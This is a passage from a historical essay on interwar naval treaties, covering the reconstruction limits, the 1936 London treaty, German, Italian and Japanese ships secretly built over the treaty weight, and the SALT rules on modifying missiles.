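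In the mid-1930s rebuild, Japan aimed for speed instead. It lengthened the stern and more than doubled the engine power, which made the ships fast enough to escort carriers. Their weight rose to about 4,500 tons above the 1922 figure, although Japan's declared weights in these years are not always reliable.

Japan made most of the improvement in speed while it was still bound by the clause. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, but under Article XXIII the limits stayed in force until the end of 1936. Haruna began her second rebuild in 1933 and finished it in 1935, and Kirishima finished hers in mid-1936. Kongo returned to service in January 1937, days after the treaty expired. Only Hiei, which Japan had partly disarmed as a training ship under the 1930 treaty, underwent nearly all of her major rebuild after the limits ended.

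### What the clause caught

The clause was most effective on features that outsiders could see. Britain, the United States and Japan did not increase the size or number of main guns on any battleship they kept. But speed, range and accuracy improved, because a navy could change them without altering the four frozen features. In Gessert and Cover's terms, the frozen features were not distinctive enough, since better engines and aiming partly substituted for thicker side armor and bigger guns.

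The opening ban should have covered these changes. In practice the list of frozen features replaced it, since a government that wanted new engines could argue that the list named four features and engines were not among them. A longer list would have had its own problems. The US Navy wrongly believed that its recent ally had raised its guns, so a rule on elevation would have been hard to check from outside. A rule on machinery would have had to separate repair from improvement. The American report in Time noted that worn boilers had slowed four of the battleships, and replacing old coal-burning boilers with new oil-burning ones both repaired and improved a ship.

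Hall (1982) concludes in his Oxford thesis, *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, that no system could have stopped competition in quality without banning all new construction or modification, or somehow halting technical progress. He credits the treaties with slowing it through smaller budgets and limits on size, and judges that a capital ship launched in 1937 was not radically different from one completed fifteen years earlier. The rebuilt ships only partly fit that judgement. Conte di Cavour was still a weak battleship in 1937, but she was faster than any battleship in the American fleet.

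## The 1936 London treaty, which limited quality and not numbers

The Washington treaty and most of the London treaty of 1930 expired on 31 December 1936, along with their ceilings on total tonnage. Britain, the United States and France had signed a successor in London on 25 March 1936. It limited the size and guns of each new ship but not the number of ships a navy could build. Of the naval treaties, it comes closest to a test of quality limits without limits on numbers.

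### Why the total tonnage ceilings lapsed

At the conference that opened in December 1935, Japan asked for a "common upper limit", a single tonnage total for the Japanese, American and British fleets. Davis (1936), the chief American delegate, later argued to the Senate in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that this was unacceptable because the countries' needs and vulnerability differed so much that equal fleets would make Japan the stronger power. The American navy had two oceans to guard, and Japan would fight close to home. According to Hall, Davis told the Japanese that a common limit would leave the United States unable to defend Alaska, the Philippines and possibly Hawaii. Japan offered to let Britain, but not the United States, exceed the limit. The British did not accept, and the Japanese delegation left on 15 January 1936.

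Davis told the senators that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States, not just Japan, refused to renew the old ratios. Britain had weakened its own case in June 1935, when it agreed that Germany could build up to 35 percent of British tonnage. France, whose fleet was about half the size of Britain's, would not discuss naval limits for the next six months. In July the British government publicly gave up on ratios.

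Britain still wanted limits on types of ship, mainly because of cost. Hall describes a November 1935 report by British officials that called for seven new battleships, twenty cruisers and four carriers. The construction budget would have to rise from £11 million to more than £36 million by 1939. To build that many ships, Britain needed each one to be small. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019) records that Britain had already proposed limiting battleships to 25,000 tons and 12-inch guns in 1930, but the Americans rejected this as inadequate for a Pacific war.

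The British also hoped governments would declare their building programmes several years ahead, which would have loosely limited numbers. France and Japan rejected the idea, and Britain settled for yearly announcements.

### The terms

The table gives the main limits from the treaty text published by the UK Foreign Office. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942.

| Type of ship | Heaviest new ship (tons) | Largest gun (inches) | Other rules |
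|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 14, or 16 if a Washington signatory refused the lower figure | No new ones under 17,500 tons, except coastal ships of up to 8,000 tons; no main guns under 10 inches |
| Aircraft carriers | 23,000 | 6.1 | No more than ten guns above 5.25 inches |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | no new ships | no new ships | A party could resume building, up to 10,000 tons, if it judged that other navies' cruisers threatened its security |
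| Cruisers with smaller guns | 8,000 | 6.1 | The same exception, up to 10,000 tons |
| Submarines | 2,000 | 5.1 | None |

The treaty capped cruisers at 8,000 tons and set a minimum of 17,500 tons for capital ships, which left a gap in which nobody could lay down either kind of ship. The gap became necessary when the limits on total tonnage ended. Under the Washington treaty, a 15,000-ton cruiser would have counted as a capital ship and used part of a navy's fixed battleship tonnage, so it was not worth building. Without those limits, a navy could have built one without giving up any battleship tonnage, and it would have outclassed every other cruiser afloat. According to Hall, the negotiators wanted to stop navies from evading the cruiser limits with "pocket battleships", the small German ships that carried 11-inch guns. The three signatories respected the gap until war began in September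 1939, only about two years after the treaty came into force.

The treaty made the rules on rebuilding old ships much looser. Under Article 3, a navy that modernised a ship whose guns already exceeded the new limits could not fit larger ones. The article did not mention armour, engines or added weight, so it dropped most of the Washington treaty's reconstruction clause. But the parties now had to report important alterations to completed ships each January, including changes in horsepower and speed, which the Washington clause had not covered.

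The treaty also gave governments several ways to depart from its limits. Hall calls the loopholes "big enough to steam a battleship through". Davis presented them as a strength, since he thought Japan had abandoned the Washington treaty because it was too rigid.

### The 14-inch limit and its collapse

Britain proposed the 14-inch limit because it did not believe a 35,000-ton ship could combine 16-inch guns with adequate armour and the speed then expected. The limit depended on all five Washington signatories accepting it by 1 April 1937, but Japan had left the conference.

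British diplomats spent the winter trying to persuade Tokyo to accept the 14-inch gun limit. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, reported in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)* that Britain would tell Japan that every other major naval power had accepted the limit, with an exception for two Soviet ships, and that a refusal was hard to square with Japan's professions of friendship. Britain approached Japan on 18 January 1937. According to Hull (1937), in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*, Japan replied that it opposed a limit on quality without one on quantity, and promised a definite answer in a week or a little more. Japan refused on 27 March.

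An earlier diplomatic telegram in the archives of the US State Department's Office of the Historian mentions British information that Japan was testing 16- and 18-inch guns. After the refusal, the Tokyo newspaper Asahi Shimbun still said that Japan would not mount larger guns on new ships, according to the Evening Post's *Naval Building* (1937). But in November 1937 Japan laid down the battleship Yamato, which carried 18.1-inch guns on a standard displacement of about 63,000 tons.

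In April 1937, a member of the House of Commons suggested that the treaty was now practically worthless. The Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, replied that he "would not at all assume that" (Hansard, 1937). But the 14-inch limit never took legal effect. Britain and France delayed ratification until Germany and the Soviet Union had accepted similar rules, and by the time the treaty came into force on 29 July 1937, the limit had returned to 16 inches.

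Britain kept to the 14-inch limit anyway. It laid down King George V and Prince of Wales on 1 January 1937, the first day after the old treaties expired, with ten 14-inch guns each. Three more ships followed with the same guns. According to Navy General Board, the Admiralty wanted 16-inch guns for its 1937 battleships but had to order the guns and mountings by late 1936, before Japan had answered. France, Italy and Germany had all begun battleships with 15-inch guns by then, and the original limit would not have applied to them because the treaty exempted ships already under construction.

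The Americans had more time. They designed the North Carolina class for twelve 14-inch guns in three turrets, but arranged the mountings so that three 16-inch guns could replace each group of four. In June 1937 the United States made its own inquiry in Tokyo. The Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported that Japan would refuse again, since its navy was no more willing than before to give up "the advantages of liberty and secrecy". The Americans then switched to nine 16-inch guns. For shells of the same shape, weight rises with the cube of the calibre, so each 16-inch shell weighed about 1.5 times as much as a 14-inch one. A salvo of nine was about 12 percent heavier than one from the original twelve guns, and 34 percent heavier than one from King George V's ten. The armour, designed to resist 14-inch shells, did not change.

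The four South Dakotas that followed carried nine 16-inch guns and heavier armour on about 35,000 tons, but were somewhat slower and more cramped. British designers concluded in 1937 and 1938 that they could just manage a similar ship. Britain had therefore been too pessimistic in its original reason for the 14-inch limit.

### The rise to 45,000 tons

Article 25 allowed the parties, after notice and consultation, to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty built ships that exceeded them. Britain, France and the United States opened talks on 31 March 1938 and on 30 June signed a protocol that raised the limit for capital ships to 45,000 tons.

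According to Navy General Board, the Americans wanted a limit of at least 45,000 tons, while the British wanted about 40,000 because their home dockyards could not take a ship more than 110 feet wide. Both countries believed the new Japanese ships would displace at least 43,000 tons, an estimate about 20,000 tons too low.

The US Navy also had its own reasons for building larger ships. It was considering faster battleships by late 1937, and its first sketches were for ships of just over 49,000 tons. The resulting Iowa class had armour similar to the South Dakotas' and the same number of 16-inch guns, though a longer model. Most of the extra 10,000 tons was used to increase speed from about 27 knots to 33, which required raising engine power from 130,000 horsepower to 212,000. Britain laid down Lion and Temeraire in mid-1939, each of about 40,500 tons with nine 16-inch guns, but never finished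 them. France began a third ship of its existing 35,000-ton type, Clemenceau, and did not finish her either.

The limits on smaller ships lasted better. Britain designed the Illustrious-class carriers to the full 23,000 tons. Like the earlier Washington cruisers, its Fiji-class cruisers were designed to be as large as the rules allowed, at 8,000 tons. They carried twelve 6-inch guns, as many as the 9,100-ton Southamptons before them.

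### What advance notification achieved

Each party had to announce its building programme in the first four months of the year. At least four months before laying a keel, it also had to send the others the ship's dimensions, standard displacement, horsepower, speed, fuel, main guns and other details, though not its armour. If it made an important change to the design before laying the keel, it had to wait another four months. It had to report again within a month of completing the ship. The information was confidential unless the government that supplied it chose to publish it, and the treaty did not provide for inspections.

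Shipping Wonders of the World, a British magazine of the period, called the agreement to exchange information one of the outstanding achievements of the conference. Britain extended the agreement to Germany and the Soviet Union by separate treaties in July 1937, to Poland and the Scandinavian countries in 1938, and to Italy at the end of that year. It removed the risk of surprise among governments that reported honestly, because a battleship took three years or more to build and rivals would have that time, plus the four months' notice, to respond. But the system depended on accurate declarations, and Germany and Italy gave false weights for Bismarck and Littorio.

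Japan would have gained detailed information about other fleets by joining, but according to Hall it valued its own secrecy more. In February 1938, after reports that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships, Britain, France and the United States asked Tokyo whether they were true. Japan declined to say, in a reply that Time reported came eight days before the deadline. Under the earlier treaties, according to Navy General Board, accusing a signatory of cheating meant accusing it of breaking international law, and nobody had solid evidence. Because Japan had not signed the 1936 treaty and would not answer, the three governments could raise their own limit without proving a violation.

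### Missing totals or a missing navy

Japan argued, with some logic, that limits on quality could not work without limits on numbers. If two navies must build identical ships, the country with more shipyards and money will eventually have the larger fleet. A limit on size alone would have ended Japan's guaranteed three-fifths of the American battleship tonnage and stopped it from making up for fewer ships with better ones, as it tried to do with Yamato.

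The naval record does not support the argument as a general rule. Between 1922 and 1930 the powers had no limit on their cruiser totals, yet nobody exceeded the 8-inch gun limit. After 1936, Britain, France and the United States designed their ships to the agreed limits without any limits on totals. The post-1936 case is fairly weak evidence, because by then they were building against Germany, Italy and Japan and not against each other. Germany is a stronger counterexample, since it had agreed to limit its total tonnage to 35 percent of Britain's and still built Bismarck well over the agreed weight.

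Japan's absence explains more of what happened. Its refusal brought back the 16-inch gun, and its secret battleships led to the 45,000-ton limit. Hall concludes that the interwar system was vulnerable because it was neither geographically nor technically comprehensive. But bringing in more countries required concessions. Germany won permission for five 10,000-ton cruisers, two more than before. The Soviet Union obtained 16-inch guns for its battleships, 7.1-inch guns for seven cruisers and a complete exemption for its Far Eastern fleet. Japan's absence would also have done more damage to a treaty with fixed totals. Hall thinks it fortunate that the democracies did not limit the size of their own fleets while Japan and Germany were free to expand.

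Hall also judges that the agreements of the later 1930s had no effect on what their signatories did. This goes too far. The Admiralty wanted 16-inch guns in 1937, but Britain had planned around a 14-inch limit that Japan then rejected, so it went to war with five new 14-inch battleships built or under construction.

The two explanations are connected, because Japan said it stayed out for lack of an acceptable limit on numbers. Parity probably would not have brought Japan in, since its navy had begun designing Yamato in late 1934, more than a year before its delegates walked out of the London conference.

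## Warships secretly built over the treaty weight

Germany and Italy understated the weight of their new battleships in the late 1930s, but the practice was older. Italy, Japan and Germany each built several classes of ship that exceeded their declared standard displacement (weight without fuel or reserve boiler water), in one case by about 30 percent. Some British, American and French ships were also too heavy, though rarely by more than 6 percent.

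The table gives the overrun as a percentage of the declared weight. The figures for Scharnhorst and Bismarck come from a German navy file, and those for Littorio from *Battleships Littorio or Vittorio Veneto Class*, an Italian naval history page. The other figures are commonly cited, and reference books can differ by several hundred tons for the same ship.

| Class | Agreement | Declared (tons) | Actual (tons) | Overrun (percent) |
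|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trento (Italy, cruisers) | Washington 1922 | 10,000 | about 10,400 | 4 |
| Zara (Italy, cruisers) | Washington 1922 | 10,000 | 11,300 to 11,700 | 13 to 17 |
| Littorio (Italy, battleships) | Washington 1922 | 35,000 | 39,900 to 40,300 | 14 to 15 |
| Myoko (Japan, cruisers) | Washington 1922 | 10,000 | about 11,000 | 10 |
| Takao (Japan, cruisers) | Washington 1922 | 9,850 | about 11,350 | 15 |
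| Mogami (Japan, cruisers) | London 1930 | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 30 |
| Deutschland (Germany, armoured ships) | Versailles 1919 | 10,000 | 10,600 to 12,100 | 6 to 21 |
| Scharnhorst (Germany, battleships) | Anglo-German 1935 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20 |
| Bismarck (Germany, battleships) | Anglo-German 1935 and 1937 | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19 |
| Kent (Britain, cruisers) | Washington 1922 | 10,000 | about 9,800 | −2 |
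| King George V (Britain, battleships) | London 1936 | 35,000 | about 36,700 | 5 |
| Lexington (US, carriers) | Washington 1922 | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9 |
| Wichita (US, cruiser) | London 1930 | 10,000 | about 10,600 | 6 |
| North Carolina (US, battleships) | London 1936 | 35,000 | about 36,600 | 5 |
| Algérie (France, cruiser) | Washington 1922 | 10,000 | about 10,100 | 1 |
| Richelieu (France, battleships) | Washington 1922 | 35,000 | about 37,250 | 6 |

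Germany did not sign the naval treaties. The Versailles treaty limited its armoured ships to 10,000 tons each, without defining how to weigh them. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of June 1935 replaced that limit with a cap on the German fleet of 35 percent of British tonnage, and provided for an exchange of information about new ships. A second agreement, in July 1937, bound Germany directly to the 35,000-ton limit for battleships. Scharnhorst, at 31,300 tons, was well below that limit, so Germany could have built her legally. Its breach was reporting her weight as 26,000 tons.

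### Growth, generous counting and false figures

Warships usually gain weight during construction, because steel plates come from the mill slightly thick and the naval staff asks for more equipment. The Japanese cruiser Furutaka, finished in 1926, is good evidence that this could happen without any intention to cheat. She was more than a tenth heavier than her designed 7,100 tons, but the treaty limit for a single cruiser was 10,000 tons and Japan had no limit on its cruiser total. The same designers produced the larger Myoko a few years later, and growth during construction probably explains much of her excess weight too.

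It also explains most of the British, American and French overruns. In a comment below his article on the Washington treaty, Naval Gazing's author wrote that basically all the treaty battleships were overweight when finished, because they entered service after the limits had lapsed at the start of the war. By then their navies were adding anti-aircraft guns and had no legal reason to save weight. This does not explain Wichita's excess weight, because she was completed early in 1939, before the limits lapsed.

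But weight growth cannot explain why a government kept declaring the old figure. When a ship is finished, the yard reads its draught and measures how far it tilts as known weights are moved across the deck, so its owners know its real displacement fairly closely.

Some ships were also overweight because navies read the definition of standard displacement generously. It included all the ammunition a ship was meant to carry in war. According to a reader's comment on Naval Gazing's article, the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage in one cruiser class as "emergency reserves" so that it did not count. The site's author added that another dodge was to leave the compartments meant to hold liquid as torpedo protection empty most of the time. Neither comment cites a document, so the evidence is weak.

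These tricks could save only a little weight. Each Zara-class cruiser carried about 155 tons of shells (157 for each of its eight guns, at 125 kilograms per shell), so leaving out half would have saved less than 1 percent of the ship's weight. The US Navy gained far more by counting the 3,000-ton allowance for old battleships towards Lexington and Saratoga, but it did so openly.

The design history of Italy's Zara class provides the stronger evidence needed to show deliberate falsification. Italian officers wanted ships with the same eight 8-inch guns as the fast, thinly protected Trento class, but with better armour and a speed of 32 knots. The designers found that this would not fit within 10,000 tons. The naval command let them exceed the limit but told them to save weight wherever they could, so they thinned the planned armour belt from 200 millimetres to 150 and removed the torpedo tubes.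 The ships were still at least 1,300 tons over the limit, but Italy declared them at 10,000 tons.

The German evidence is more direct, because the navy wrote the false figures next to the true ones. *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, from the Harvard Law School Library's Nuremberg Trials Project, reproduces a navy paper of 18 February 1938 that prosecutors used against Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's commander. It lists the actual and reported displacement of Scharnhorst and of "F", later named Bismarck. PHDN, a French history site, has the transcript of the hearing where the prosecution read the paper out, which includes a statement that both classes were 20 percent over the reported weight.

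The paper also lists false draughts. Germany told Britain that Scharnhorst drew 7.50 metres, but she actually drew 8.55. The difference is consistent with the 5,300 tons Germany hid, because a ship of her length and beam sinks about one metre deeper for every 5,000 tons added.

Raeder did not dispute the breach when he testified in 1946. *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, on the Battleship Bismarck Website, reprints extracts in which he explained the extra weight. He said that Germany would have few battleships, so the navy added internal walls (bulkheads) to make them harder to sink. This took a great deal of extra steel, and the designers, who had not built a heavy warship for years, had to send the yards supplementary orders. He called the result unfortunate because German river mouths were too shallow for ships that sat deep in the water.

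This may well be true of Scharnhorst, but it does not fit the next entry in the file, a planned battleship that the yards had not begun. She was to displace 56,200 tons, and the navy considered reporting 46,850, 45,000 or 43,000, each with its own false draught. The officers were choosing a number for its effect abroad. One department advised against announcing more than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan were likely to publish, so that nobody could hold Germany responsible for an arms race.

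Raeder's lawyer also pointed out that the 1937 agreement let either party exceed its limits in certain circumstances. The British prosecutor replied that a party that did so had to notify the other. Germany could therefore have lawfully built a heavier ship, but Britain would have known and could have responded.

The evidence for the Deutschland class is more circumstantial. Each of the three ships was heavier than the last, while the declared weight stayed at 10,000 tons. Weight growth could explain the first ship's 600 extra tons, but it is a poor explanation for the third ship's excess, because the navy ordered that ship after it had the first two to learn from.

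### What rival navies knew

The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements made between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of any naval treaty had considered an inspection agency. Governments relied on each other's good faith and on their own naval attachés. The attachés seldom complained of lacking information, except about Japan's Pacific islands.

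Observers could check a ship's length, beam and guns. Its weight was much harder to judge, because its draught also depended on how much fuel it was carrying. The Italian Zara-class cruiser Gorizia is an example of this difficulty.

With full tanks, Gorizia displaced about 14,300 tons, of which some 2,600 were fuel and boiler water. A ship that met the 10,000-ton limit would have displaced 12,600 tons with the same supplies. Gorizia was about 180 metres long at the waterline and 20.6 metres wide, and a hull of that size sinks about 10 centimetres deeper for every 270 tons added. The extra 1,700 tons therefore pushed her down by just over 60 centimetres. But if she had burned 1,700 tons of fuel, she would have floated as high as a ship within the limit with full tanks, and an attaché on the quay could not have told the two apart.

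In 1936 Gorizia evacuated Italian citizens from the Spanish Civil War and then visited Germany. On the voyage home a tank of aviation petrol exploded, and she had to put into Gibraltar, a British naval base. British dockyard inspectors found that she was far over the treaty limit. Unlike an attaché, a dockyard can measure the shape of the hull below the waterline, which gives the displacement at any draught, and find out how much fuel is in the tanks.

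Britain does not appear to have protested publicly. The Navy General Board explained such silence by saying that an accusation was legally grave and solid evidence was lacking. That explanation fits most cases but not this one, since the evidence was in a British dock. Timing probably mattered more, because the Washington treaty had only months to run and Britain was trying to repair relations with Italy after its conquest of Ethiopia.

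A protest would also have gained Britain little. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's study, the traditional remedy for a proven violation was to release the other parties from the treaty. Britain did not want that while it was trying to persuade other countries to keep their ships small.

The same study concluded that signatories appeared to have honoured the naval treaties, including the 1935 Anglo-German agreement, and that the evidence did not support the Nuremberg charge about oversized battleships. The navy file and Raeder's testimony contradict this. The Italian and German cases also weaken the study's broader finding that governments mostly kept agreements they had negotiated and broke those imposed on them, since Italy had negotiated the Washington treaty and Germany had asked for the 1935 agreement.

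The Admiralty had wanted that agreement partly to get firm information about German naval building. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) describes the notice the Admiralty received from the German naval attaché, Captain Erwin Wassner, on 13 November 1935. The notice listed each ship at 26,000 tons, with a waterline length of 226 metres and a beam of 30 metres. The length and beam were accurate, but the weight and draught were wrong. A photograph could have confirmed only the length and beam.

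Foreign experts would have noticed a larger lie about a ship's weight. At Nuremberg, Raeder's lawyer asked whether any foreign expert who saw Scharnhorst at sea would realise that a ship planned at 10,000 tons had grown to 26,000. Raeder answered, "Yes, of course."

Japan's Mogami caused more suspicion because Tokyo announced fifteen 6.1-inch guns and a speed of about 37 knots on 8,500 tons, a combination that other navies' designers could not match. According to a much-repeated story, the head of British warship design said that the Japanese must be building in cardboard or lying. Neither Britain nor the United States formally accused Japan. Instead, Britain built the large cruisers of the Southampton class, with twelve 6-inch guns, and the United States built those of the Brooklyn class, with fifteen. Both were responding to the guns, which they could count, so understating the ship's weight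 did little to prevent the reaction.

### Tomozuru and the trouble with Mogami

Japanese designers put unusually heavy armament on small hulls. The 1930 London treaty encouraged this for the smallest warships, because it did not count ships of 600 tons or less towards any total. Japan used the exemption for the Chidori class of torpedo boats, which were designed to weigh about 535 tons and carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes. A full-sized Japanese destroyer of the time had six such guns but weighed more than three times as much.

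The danger lies in how high the added weight sits. If a ship weighs W tons and the yard adds w tons at a height h above her centre of gravity, the centre of gravity rises by

w × h / (W + w)

Adding 20 tons of guns five metres above the centre of gravity of a 600-ton boat raises that centre by 16 centimetres. On a 10,000-ton cruiser, the same guns raise it by one centimetre. The force that brings a rolling ship upright depends on how far the centre of gravity lies below a point fixed by the hull's shape. In a small warship that distance may be only about half a metre, so a 16-centimetre rise removes a large part of it.

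On 12 March 1934 one of the class, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm during a night exercise near Sasebo, killing about 100 of her crew. Investigators blamed excessive weight high in the ship. The navy removed the chief designer, Fujimoto Kikuo, and reviewed the stability of its whole fleet. It gave the surviving boats lighter guns, took out half their torpedo tubes and added ballast, which left them heavier than before.

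Mogami was then under construction, and the designers reduced the height of her superstructure. But they kept the thin plating and extensive electric welding they had used to save weight, although Japanese yards had not yet mastered welding. On her trials in 1935, seams cracked and the hull distorted enough to interfere with the turning of her turrets. That September, a typhoon struck the fleet, damaging the hulls of Mogami and her sister ship Mikuma and tearing the bows off two destroyers.

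The navy withdrew both cruisers from service for rebuilding. Workers strengthened the hulls and added bulges for stability, which reduced their speed by about two knots. The two later ships of the class, Suzuya and Kumano, did not enter service until the autumn of 1937, with many of the corrections built in. Japan therefore paid to build and then rebuild cruisers that had looked impossible on 8,500 tons. They were far heavier than that from the start, and were still too weak for their guns.

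### Why calibre was harder to fake

The Mogami class's guns complied with the treaty while it was in force. In 1939 and 1940, after the limits had ended, Japan replaced the five triple 6.1-inch turrets on each of the four ships with twin 8-inch turrets. The ships, which the London treaty had counted as light cruisers, became heavy cruisers of about 12,400 tons with ten 8-inch guns each. With these and two new Tone-class ships, Japan had eighteen heavy cruisers, six more than the treaty had allowed. Japan reused some of the discarded turrets on the battleships Yamato and Musashi.

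Historians generally think the designers had prepared for the exchange of turrets. The similar size of the mountings supports this, though the fit was imperfect because the second turret's longer 8-inch barrels got in the way of the turret in front. The United States had also prepared North Carolina for larger guns, but the 1936 treaty provided for that.

Japan waited because it could not have hidden the change. Any photograph would have shown that the new turrets had two barrels instead of three. Unlike gun calibre, a ship's weight can also increase by a few hundred tons at a time.

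In 1934 Raeder asked Hitler for thicker armour and a third 11-inch turret on the ships that became Scharnhorst and Gneisenau. According to extracts on the Battleship Bismarck Website, Hitler approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons for the time being and held back the turret, because he did not want to endanger the coming naval negotiations with Britain. The navy privately expected the ships to reach 25,000 or 26,000 tons once it could add the turret. Raeder testified that Hitler did not want to draw foreign attention by disclosing the ships' tonnage or very high speed.

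Calibre was still not always easy to learn. Papers Past's *Sea Terror*, a cable from October 1934, repeated a report by The Times's naval correspondent that Italy's Littorio and Vittorio Veneto would have 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The ships actually weighed about 40,000 tons and carried 15-inch guns, and the true calibre was known by the time they were completed. Japan officially described Yamato's 18.1-inch guns as 40-centimetre (15.7-inch) weapons and kept the secret for most of the war, but it had already left the treaties and allowed no foreigner near the ship.

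### How much advantage the extra weight bought

Between individual ships, the gain could be large. The Zaras carried three times as much armour as the Trentos, with the same guns, and were among the best-protected heavy cruisers of the 1930s. A Washington-type cruiser would have been at a disadvantage against one on equal terms.

But such a meeting seldom happened during the war. In March 1941, near Cape Matapan in Greece, a torpedo from an aircraft disabled Pola, the newest of the four. Zara and Fiume went back to protect her, and in the dark they met three British battleships at close range. The British sank all three cruisers. No cruiser, whether within the treaty weight or over it, could have carried enough armour to resist 15-inch shells at that distance.

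Bismarck exceeded the treaty weight by a fifth, but this did not give her a matching advantage in firepower over ships closer to the limit. Her eight 15-inch guns fired a salvo of about 6.4 tonnes. North Carolina, only 5 percent over the limit, fired about 11 tonnes from nine 16-inch guns, though she was slower and had thinner side armour. The American designers favoured guns while the Germans favoured speed and protection, and that choice affected firepower more than 5,000 tons of extra weight did.

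False weights also let a navy exceed its total allowance, because the treaties counted ships by the ton. The eight cruisers of the Myoko and Takao classes together weighed about 10,000 tons more than declared, the weight of a ninth cruiser. Under the 1930 treaty, Japan could build about 51,000 tons of new cruisers with smaller guns, and it planned six at roughly 8,500 tons each. At the true weight of Mogami, one of the six, the same allowance would have covered only four.

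Germany gained less in this way, because it never had time to build up to the total tonnage it was allowed. Raeder testified that his fleet did not exceed that total before the war. His lawyer calculated that the agreement allowed 183,750 tons of battleships. At their real weights, the four new battleships came to 146,000 tons and the three ships of the Deutschland class added about 34,000, so Raeder's claim narrowly holds.

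Naval Gazing argues that the limits were still useful when navies cheated. A "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was better than one that kept to the limit, but it was much less dangerous than the 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns that a navy might have built without any limits. The table supports this for most of the ships. Every overrun except Mogami's was about 20 percent or less, and no ship carried guns above the agreed calibre while the limits were in force. The argument depends on rivals being able to notice a larger fraud, as they could from a warship's length and guns.

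## SALT I and SALT II rules on changing a missile

When the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit long-range missiles in 1972, each could photograph the other's silos from space but could not weigh the missiles inside. Their first agreement therefore limited the silos. In 1979 they tried to write rules for the missiles themselves, and had to decide how much a country could change a missile before it counted as a new one.

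### What SALT I froze

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the five-year Interim Agreement, the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive missiles, in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The text in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972 and capped SLBM launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their existing missiles and launchers.

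The agreement put two limits on this right. Neither country could convert a launcher for a light ICBM into one for a heavy ICBM, and neither could "significantly" increase the dimensions of its silos. Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, said that "significantly" meant more than 10 to 15 percent. His Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, replied that this matched his government's understanding.

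The silo limit was looser than it sounds. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume grows with its depth and with the square of its diameter. A 15 percent increase adds 15 percent to the volume if it applies only to depth, 32 percent if it applies only to diameter, and 52 percent if it applies to both. The two delegates' statements did not settle whether a country could increase both.

The ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones had a worse flaw, because the two sides never agreed on what a heavy missile was. On the day of the signing, the American delegation said that it regretted this and that the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. It also said it expected the Soviet side to take this into account, but the Soviet side had not accepted the definition and so was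 not bound by it.

### How the SS-19 fitted through the gap

The largest light ICBM in 1972 was the Soviet SS-11. (The "SS" names are American labels.) The later SS-11s weighed about 50 tonnes at launch, according to figures commonly cited today, and the SS-19, which replaced many of them, weighed a little over 100. The SS-19 was about a quarter longer and a quarter wider, which roughly doubled its volume, and it could deliver more than three times the weight. It carried up to six MIRVs (warheads aimed at separate targets), while most SS-11s carried a single warhead.

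A missile does not fill its silo, so designers can enlarge the missile by more than they enlarge the silo. Soviet engineers rebuilt SS-11 silos to hold the SS-19, and the number of launchers stayed the same. The Soviet Union eventually deployed about 360 SS-19s, which could carry six warheads each, or more than 2,000 in total.

Under the American definition the SS-19 was plainly a heavy missile, and critics in Washington accused Moscow of cheating. The accusation was weak in law, since the only words the SS-19 contradicted were a unilateral American statement. American intelligence was also slow to establish the missile's size. A critic's paper in the agency's archive, the CIA's *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, reports that the first flight test took place in early 1973, but that analysts needed until early 1975 to estimate the missile's size and throw-weight confidently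 enough to question the Soviets. (Throw-weight is the weight a missile can deliver: its warheads, the device that releases them, and decoys.)

The Americans adjusted their position as the SS-19 entered service. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* gives the draft of SALT II as of 13 November 1975. The Americans now proposed to call an ICBM heavy if it exceeded the largest non-heavy ICBM deployed before the new treaty's signature, so the SS-19 would have set the threshold. They also tried to tighten the silo rule by requiring that any increases in depth and diameter add up to no more than 15 percent. The Soviet delegation preferred to keep the words "10-15 percent" without a limit on the sum.

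### The American proposal of March 1977

President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed on the outline of SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each country would be allowed up to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, and up to 1,320 of these could be launchers for missiles with MIRVs. Jimmy Carter, who took office in January 1977, thought these limits were too high and also wanted to slow the improvement of missiles. In March he sent his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, to Moscow with a much more ambitious plan.

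The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), a Soviet transcript of the meetings, includes the text that Vance handed to the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. On numbers, it cut the total to between 1,800 and 2,000 and limited ICBMs with MIRVs to 550. On quality it went further than any earlier proposal for missiles:

- neither country could develop, test or deploy a new ICBM;
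- neither could modify the ICBMs it already had;
- each could test-fire its existing ICBMs only six times a year, and its SLBMs six times a year.

Under the text, the United States would stop work on the MX, its planned large ICBM, and give up improving its Minuteman and Titan missiles. The Soviet Union would give up improving the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19.

The cap on flight tests addressed accuracy, because engineers learn how accurate a missile is by firing it and seeing how the warheads scatter. If each firing carries one warhead and the errors are purely random, an estimate of the scatter has a typical error of about 1/(2√n) after n firings, or about 20 percent after six firings and 10 percent after 25. A government limited to six firings a year would therefore need about four years to make 25, and it would also need some of those firings to check that older missiles still worked.

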